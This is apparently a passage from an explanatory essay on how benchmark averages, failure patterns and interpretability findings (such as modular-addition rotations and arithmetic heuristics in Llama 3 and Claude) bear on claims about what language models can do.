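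An average can also hide where the failures lie. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* gives GPT-5's results on a set of logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes these two:

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 14/20 |
| Solo | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 14/20 |

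GPT-5 scored 70% on both Mosaic and Solo. On Mosaic, it did worse as the puzzles got harder. On Solo, it solved nearly all the normal and hard puzzles but none of the five easy ones. It produced about 800 tokens for each easy puzzle, compared with about 1,270 for each trivial one, so it may have misread something or answered too soon. Somebody should look at the five easy puzzles before counting these failures against GPT-5's ability.

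### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. They used four versions of the question that differed only in the numbers.

GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Each result comes from 60 attempts, so the failures were not occasional slips. Averaging over the four versions of the problem hides this difference. GPT-4o had the best average in the study, 65%, but it too did very well on some versions and badly on others.

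Nezhurina and colleagues then changed only the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in the family. Most models got nearly all of these right, so trouble with arithmetic or family words is unlikely to explain the failures. But four pairs of numbers are too few to show which feature of a pair causes the failures. GPT-4's failures persisted, like GAP's, but nobody could predict which numbers it would fail on. A majority vote would not have helped, because the models' most common answer on the hard versions was wrong.

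Nezhurina and colleagues saw similar swings in two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports similar swings in smaller models trained on the output of larger reasoning models, although these smaller models did much better than the largest standard models. The results are more than a year old and don't show how current models would do.

### Easier puzzles and worse answers

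In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 famous puzzles to make them trivial. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some mathematics. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon.

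| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% |

Averaging the two columns would hide that all four models did worse on the easier problems. To find out why, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy versions with new stories. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55% of them in the familiar wording and 66% with a new story. Every model tested on both did better with the new story, which suggests that the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the failures.

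The evidence is weaker for o3. On the same 64 items, it solved 73% of the originals and 75% of the easy versions, so its drop on the full set may depend on which puzzles the set included.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that included newer models. It used 30 riddles with the trick removed from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

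| | Riddles | Trick removed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The models and the people had almost the same overall scores, but the models did better on the riddles and the people did better on the altered questions, which had no trick. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered questions came from treating the question as if it had a trick. If a model could recite more of a riddle from memory, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to answer the altered version correctly.

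The nine models also differed in ways their average doesn't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time overall and had the smallest drop. None of the models used extended reasoning, so these results don't show how often they would make the same mistake with it.

### Reporting results by kind of item

As in the addition example, an overall score depends on the mix of items in the test. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered versions. A model that solved every original and half the altered versions would score 57% on this collection, but 93% if there were 149 originals and 25 altered versions.

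In a 2023 article in Science, Ryan Burnell and colleagues urged AI researchers to break their results down by features of the test items and to publish the result for every item. Others can then regroup the results to test suspicions the original testers never had.

A breakdown can make a low score more informative too. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the best score of six models on a set of visual tasks, but it solved only 9 of 85 items, or 10.6%. People averaged 96%. GPT-5.5 solved nothing on 11 of the 17 tasks. Its nine successes therefore all came from the other six tasks, where it got 30% right. (Without the images, it solved two of the 85, so one or two of its successes may have been guesses.)

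However, each task had only five items. No successes in five attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, by the same reasoning as for a clean record. Small groups can also show patterns that aren't real. If SCATTER processed 20 kinds of document, five of each, there would be about an 82% chance that it got at least two wrong in at least one kind. As with any failure found by searching, an analyst would have to test new items of that kind before calling it a weakness.

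Testers also have to decide what counts as a kind. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, propose groups that they call "capability slices". The items in a slice are alike in four respects:

- what information the model has to work from, such as a long passage or only its memory
- what type of task it is
- which operations the answer requires, such as counting or comparing
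- what form the answer must take

Li and colleagues diagnose a weakness only when the model keeps failing on items in the same slice.

The form of the answer explained one of Li and colleagues' own results. After further training, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, from about 47 to 25. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, which spoiled the output. The training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. When Li and colleagues put it back, the score rose to 66. Anyone who saw only the overall score might have thought that the model had become worse at reasoning.

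A theory can also suggest the kinds in advance. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and several small language models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences, then tested them on passive ones such as "The … has been blorked by the …". In one experiment, the verb's subjects were people and its objects were drinks, so it could mean something like "sipped". In another, the subjects were white things and the objects were red things, which fits no English verb. People handled the passive in both experiments, but the models succeeded only when the verb could have a familiar meaning. Averaging over all the experiments would have made this look like a partial ability with no clear boundary.

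### How reliable does a model need to be?

The answer depends on what an error costs and how easily somebody can catch it. Suppose that an undetected error in the accounts costs the company $50 and that a clerk can check a document for $1 and will always find the error. It is cheaper not to check if

failure rate × $50 < $1,

which means a failure rate below 2%. If an error costs $5,000, the failure rate has to be below 0.02%. By the rule of three, the company would need a clean record on 150 documents in the first case and 15,000 in the second. SCATTER and GAP both fail far too often to work unchecked on all the documents. But GAP could handle the ordinary bills by itself, since the company knows where it fails.

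Some uses need only a low success rate. A mathematician who can check proofs automatically can use a model that finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts, because the failed attempts use up little more than computing time. Likewise, an attacker who can recognize working malware can use a model that rarely produces it.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability from agents that act without supervision. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable if nobody reviews it. They also exclude safety from their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. The most common violation in their customer-service tests was charging or refunding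 the wrong amount.

For the most dangerous failures, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, an aircraft system would have to run for three billion hours without such an error to show that it meets that target. Engineers therefore also have to work out in advance how a system could fail.

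### How to word the claim

A useful claim about a model's ability states which model it was, what items it faced and how the tester chose them, the conditions, the success rate and the known exceptions. One form of words is:

*[Model and version], under [conditions], got [rate] of [number and kind of items, and how the tester chose them] right. Known exceptions: [kinds of item], where it got [rate] right.*

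For GAP, this might read: "The September version of GAP, given one attempt at each scanned document, entered the right amount for all 900 ordinary bills in a random sample from last year's accounts. The known exception is credit notes, where it got none of 100 right." GAP's failure rate on ordinary bills is probably below about 0.3%, by the rule of three.

The exceptions should describe a kind of item that people can recognize before the model answers. "It sometimes makes mistakes" would be true of GAP, but it wouldn't help the company decide which documents to give the clerk. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested have more useful exceptions, such as stories about an object on top of a container.

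The same form works for the models in the original dispute: "The 2023 releases of GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, each of which required 16 correct completions. The known exceptions are stories about transparent containers, where GPT-4 answered 20% of questions correctly with replies of at most 30 tokens." Kosinski and Ullman could both accept this and still disagree about whether GPT-4 had theory of mind.

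## Can evidence from inside a model decide the question?

A record of right and wrong answers doesn't show how a model reached them. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining the model itself, since they can read and change every number in it. They call this work interpretability.

Evidence from inside a model may help with a problem that testing alone can't solve. No finite number of right answers excludes a rule like quus, which differs from addition only for numbers nobody has tried. But if we found a procedure for addition inside the model and could show that it produced the model's answers, we would have a reason to expect right answers on new sums too. Chen and colleagues mention this as one reason to look inside a system even if we think an ability consists only in what the system does.

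### Addition by rotation

The small network whose memorized answers interfered with its general procedure is still one of the clearest examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37 because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113). It eventually got nearly all the others right, and it can't have memorized those answers because it had never seen them.

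Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did this:

1. The network turns each number into a rotation. Imagine a hand that makes 14/113 of a full turn for every unit. After 100 units it has gone round 12 times and stands 44/113 of the way through another turn. After 50 units it stands at 22/113.
2. It combines the two rotations, which gives 66/113. It does this with the school formulas for adding angles, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
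3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which is the cosine of the angle between the combined rotation and the rotation for c. The score is 1 if they match and lower if they don't. The hand for 37 stands at 66/113, so 37 scores 1.

One hand isn't enough to separate 37 from 45, because 37 scores 1 and 45 scores 0.998. The numbers are eight units apart, and over eight units the hand moves 112/113 of a turn, ending up almost where it was. The network therefore adds up the scores from five hands, which move 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn per unit. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

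Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. Its predictions got clearly worse when they removed any one of the five rotations, and better when they removed everything except those five from its final scores. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons (units that each hold a single number) with the formulas they thought those neurons were computing, and its accuracy didn't change.

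The general-method claim is therefore true of this network, and the evidence for it goes beyond the test results. A failure would still have meant different things at different points in training. The network developed the general method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, before further training had removed the memorized answers, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as "noise". If tested on a new pair after 9,000 passes, the network would probably have answered wrongly, although most of the method was already in place.

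After training, a wrong answer would most likely mean that the network had calculated the scores too roughly. Because the network is deterministic, it would give the same wrong answer every time. So even a failure that persists under resampling can be compatible with a general method.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests that only two kinds of mechanism matter much in modular addition, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. If so, Ullman's choice between memorization and a general method covers all the options for this task. Larger models seem to have more than these two kinds of mechanism.

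### Addition by shortcuts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four language models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In the later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to get these problems right.

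Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely.

Together, the patterns can give the answer, though no single one does. For 226 − 68 = 158, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. Suppose we add two invented neurons. One favours answers that end in 8, because the two numbers end in 6 and 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. The other favours results from 140 to 165, which leaves only 158. In the real models, each neuron only slightly changes the candidates' scores, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

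Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and say it is neither memorization nor a robust algorithm. The model has stored many rules of thumb that apply to 226 − 68, but not the answer itself. This resembles the partial method we compared earlier with memorization and a general method.

The shortcuts also help produce the model's answers. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% to about 66% on average on the problems to which that type applied, and fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right, partly because several unrelated shortcuts also contribute to the right answer on every problem.

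Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong and found that the failures were not due to a lack of shortcuts. The failed problems had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The difference was small, so it explains the failures only in part.

If one of these models fails on an unusual sum, the failure shows that its shortcuts didn't combine to give the right answer. It doesn't show that the shortcuts were missing, and the same ones may work on the next sum. But we also can't dismiss the failure as a slip in a general method, because the model doesn't seem to have one. The evidence from inside the model therefore counts against the claim that it has a general method, even if we never find a failure.

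Like the bag of heuristics, the small network with the rotating hands adds up several clues, none of which is reliable alone. But its five clues together pick out the right answer for every pair of numbers, and one can check this with arithmetic. Nobody can give a similar guarantee for the bag of heuristics, which gets some problems wrong. A method is general if its parts together cover the whole domain, even if each part is small.

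### How Claude adds two numbers

In 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study that traced the steps between input and output in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to an online review of the study, Claude added numbers using learned rules of thumb and something like a look-up table, rather than a standard algorithm. One internal feature, for example, is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5.

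The last digit alone doesn't determine the sum, so the model also needs a rough estimate of its size. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 88 to 97 would be enough, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

A model could easily memorize a table of the last digits of sums, which needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. The table gives the correct last digit for whole numbers of any length. For example, the entry for 6 + 9 works for 7,436 + 2,859 as well as for 36 + 59. So a part of a model can rely on memorization and still never fail.

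If Claude adds in this way, we should be able to tell from its mistakes which part went wrong. An answer of 85 or 105 to 36 + 59 would suggest that the table worked but the estimate of the size was bad, while 94 would suggest a good estimate and a fault in the table. On an unusual input, such as two very long numbers, we should expect errors in the leading or middle digits long before the last digit goes wrong. A tester who marked these answers only as right or wrong would not see which part had failed.

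Asking the model how it adds can't replace this kind of study, because a model trained on thousands of explanations of carrying could produce a good one whether or not it carries. Anthropic points out that there are limits to what we can learn about a model by talking to it, and that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either.

### A street map with impossible streets

The ability to navigate seems to require something like a map. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes. The model predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained streets that could not exist, and its accuracy fell when the researchers forced it to take detours. Chen and colleagues cite the study as a case where good performance was misleading.

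A model with a bad map can still give good directions. Suppose it can't tell two junctions apart, but taxis nearly always go straight on at both. The confusion will cause no errors, because "straight on" is the right prediction at either one. Now suppose the road ahead is closed, so taxis have to turn left, but only one of the junctions has a street on the left. The model will send some taxis left where there is no street, and a map drawn from its predictions would show a street there.

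The driverless car that hit a barrier when the examiner closed a street was replaying one recorded drive, but the taxi model could have learned thousands of real streets and still have confused some junctions. Its failures on detours are therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that it had a correct map of the city than against the claim that it had learned a good deal about the streets.

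Chen and colleagues note that the researchers inferred this map from sequences of the model's predictions. The map is therefore behavioural evidence, arranged to show how the model represents the city. Unlike a list of wrong turns, it also shows where to expect the next failure.

Researchers can disagree about a model's internal map even when the model plays well. Chen and colleagues mention a language model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers were able to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, which looks like evidence of understanding. According to a later analysis cited by Nikankin and colleagues, the same kind of model finds legal moves with many separate heuristics. These findings are compatible, because the model could use a collection of heuristics to track the board. Nikankin and colleagues think heuristics would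 be enough to predict legal moves robustly, so in this case heuristics need not lead to failures.

### Rules and exceptions in the same network

Many tasks require both a rule and some memorized items. To form English past tenses, a speaker needs the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and must remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová built a simple mathematical model of such tasks in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026).

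In their model, a learner sees many examples, each a list of numbers labeled plus or minus. Most labels follow a hidden rule: multiply each number by a fixed weight, add up the results, and take the sign of the total. A coin toss decides the labels of the remaining examples, the "facts", which the learner can only memorize. The learner isn't told which examples follow the rule.

Farné and colleagues then test separately whether the learner applies the rule to new examples and whether it recalls the facts. Three idealized learners would score as follows.

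| Learner | New examples | Memorized facts |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the rule | 100% | 50% |
| Has only stored its examples | 50% | 100% |
| Has done both | 100% | 100% |

(Someone who knows only the rule gets half the facts right because a coin toss agrees with the rule half the time.)

The third row is possible. Farné and colleagues show that a network with enough spare capacity can both learn the rule and store the facts. How it divides its capacity depends on its design and on how strongly training penalizes large weights. A stronger penalty can make the network better at the rule and worse at the facts. Some of the networks they analyze are equally good at the rule when tuned for it but differ a lot when they must do both. In an experiment with images, deeper networks had much less trouble combining the two.

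A wrong answer about a fact is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule, and can even be evidence that the model has learned it. If a model gives "goed" as the past tense of "go", it probably didn't copy that word from anywhere. The error suggests that the model has the rule for regular verbs but lacks one exception.

In real language, it is harder to say which parts a model has memorized. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) examines the German words for "the". The right form depends on the noun's gender and grammatical case, and the same form can serve several combinations. "Der", for example, goes with masculine nouns as the subject of a sentence, but also with feminine nouns in the dative and genitive cases. A model that follows the rule would work out the gender and case and then choose the form, while one that has memorized associations would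 have learned which form tends to go with which surrounding words.

Drechsel and colleagues took two combinations of gender and case at a time, such as masculine subjects ("der") and feminine subjects ("die"), and calculated how the weights of six models would have to change to swap the two forms. They trained the method to leave all other combinations alone. Applying the changes often altered other combinations too, and the changes for different pairs affected many of the same neurons. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations.

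The conclusion is rightly limited to "at least partly", and even that may be questionable. A model could work out gender and case correctly and then use some of the same neurons each time it produces "der". Changing those neurons would then affect other cases even though the model was following the rule.

### Measuring memorization in bits

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* compares models' predictions with the best that a known grammar allows. Each string in the grammar has six words, one from each of six categories, each containing ten words. Five of the categories always come in the same order, and the sixth comes either first or last.

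The study measures in bits how improbable a string is under a model, where each extra bit means the string is half as probable.

| What the model knows | Probability of a grammatical string | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 60^6 | 35.4 |
| The whole grammar | 1 in 2 × 10^6 | 20.9 |
| Exactly which strings were in the training data | 1 in 10^6 | 19.9 |

The first two rows come from the study. We calculated the third from the size of the training data, which contained one million of the two million grammatical strings. A model that averages fewer than 20.9 bits per training string must have memorized something about those strings.

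By memorizing training data in this way, the model can gain at most one bit on familiar strings. It may lose far more on new strings, because a model that had only memorized its training data would give them zero probability.

The study trained models of three sizes. At first, all three improved on familiar and new strings together, which suggests they were learning the grammar. The smallest stayed close to the 20.9-bit limit on both. The largest later went past the limit on familiar strings and became much worse on new ones. By the end, it assigned a higher probability to almost every familiar string than to almost every new one.

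The two larger models learned the general pattern first and partly lost it later, whereas the network that did clock addition memorized first. One likely reason is that Nanda and colleagues penalized large weights, which helped remove the memorized answers, while the grammar study used no such penalty. A failure late in training therefore doesn't show that a model never had a general method. If a company keeps training a model, tests of an earlier version may not accurately predict how the current one behaves.

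### Where one mechanism ends

A model may have a general rule for some items, memorized answers for others, and shortcuts that overlap with both. If it fails on one item, either none of these produced the right answer there or a wrong answer outweighed the right one. All three may still work normally on other items. So a failure on an unfamiliar item doesn't always favour memorization, as it would if the model could only have memorized its answers or learned a general method.

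Some outputs may come from something between memorization and generalization. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) sorts the pictures produced by image generators into three groups: close copies of training pictures, new pictures, and pictures he calls spurious. A spurious picture resembles nothing in the training data, but the generator repeatedly produces near-copies of it. Spurious pictures are most common when the training set is just too large for the generator to memorize, and they become rare again as the set grows.

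A check for copying would count these spurious pictures as original. Similarly, showing that a correct answer wasn't in a model's training text rules out copying, but it doesn't show whether the model has a method that works in general.

Testers should look for the boundary by changing one feature of the failed item at a time, as with the long products that need no carrying. Evidence from inside the model can suggest which feature to change first.

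### Mechanisms that are present but idle

Finding a mechanism in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activity. Drechsel and colleagues note that a probe's success doesn't show that the information affects the model's answers. The model may be like the physics student who has Newton's law of gravitation encoded in her brain but keeps misapplying it.

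Researchers usually test whether a model relies on a mechanism by removing it and checking whether the answers change, as Nanda and colleagues did with the rotations. But when Nikankin and colleagues switched off one kind of shortcut, the model often still answered correctly by using others. So if removing a mechanism has little effect, the model may not be using it, or other mechanisms may be making up for its loss.

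It is also risky to conclude that a mechanism is absent because nobody has found it. About 9% of the important neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study fitted none of their patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that people tend to look for patterns they can make sense of. The models they studied also treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and the researchers warn that models that process one digit at a time, as a person does when adding in columns, might work differently.

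### From 113 numbers to theory of mind

Nanda and colleagues' network had one layer and did one task, and they say working out its method took a lot of manual effort. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric approach in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, so the result isn't limited to one kind of network. But both studies cover only modular addition. The grammar study used tiny models and an invented language. The studies of Llama 3 and Claude examined much larger models, but only on simple sums, and both models are now old.

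The main obstacle to applying these methods to Sam and her bag of popcorn may be the lack of an agreed description of theory of mind, rather than the model's size. Mathematicians know what a correct procedure for addition is, so researchers can recognize one even in an unfamiliar form such as rotation, but psychologists still disagree about how theory of mind works in people. If we found a mechanism in GPT-4 that connected what a character sees with what she believes, we would still have to decide whether it was theory of mind or a shortcut that often gives the same answers.

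Evidence from inside a model could still help with narrower questions. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a high probability even when the bag was transparent. Researchers with access to such a model's internals could check whether the label produced that answer directly, or whether the model represented that Sam could see the popcorn but didn't use that information. If Ullman's suspicion is right, they should find the first. The missing step that Pi and colleagues describe might be the second.

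### Does the mechanism have the last word?

Anyone who agrees with Dr Decode that understanding consists in what a system has inside it will treat these findings as the most direct evidence available. Dr Benchmark, who judges by performance, will treat them as indirect evidence at best. If a bag of heuristics got every sum right, Dr Benchmark would say that the model can add, and could reasonably argue that "add" means nothing more than getting sums right.

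Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice between these views should depend on what we want from the system. If we want a tool, performance matters most. If we are studying a chess program to learn how it wins, we care about what is inside it. A bank that buys a model to add up its accounts wants a tool, so it has no reason to prefer rotations to shortcuts if both give the right totals.

But even the bank has to rely on the model for sums that nobody has checked. If the bank's engineers learn that the model gets last digits from a table and estimates the rest, they know to test it on long columns of large figures before trusting it with such sums. Dr Benchmark can accept this use of the evidence without changing his view of what an ability is.
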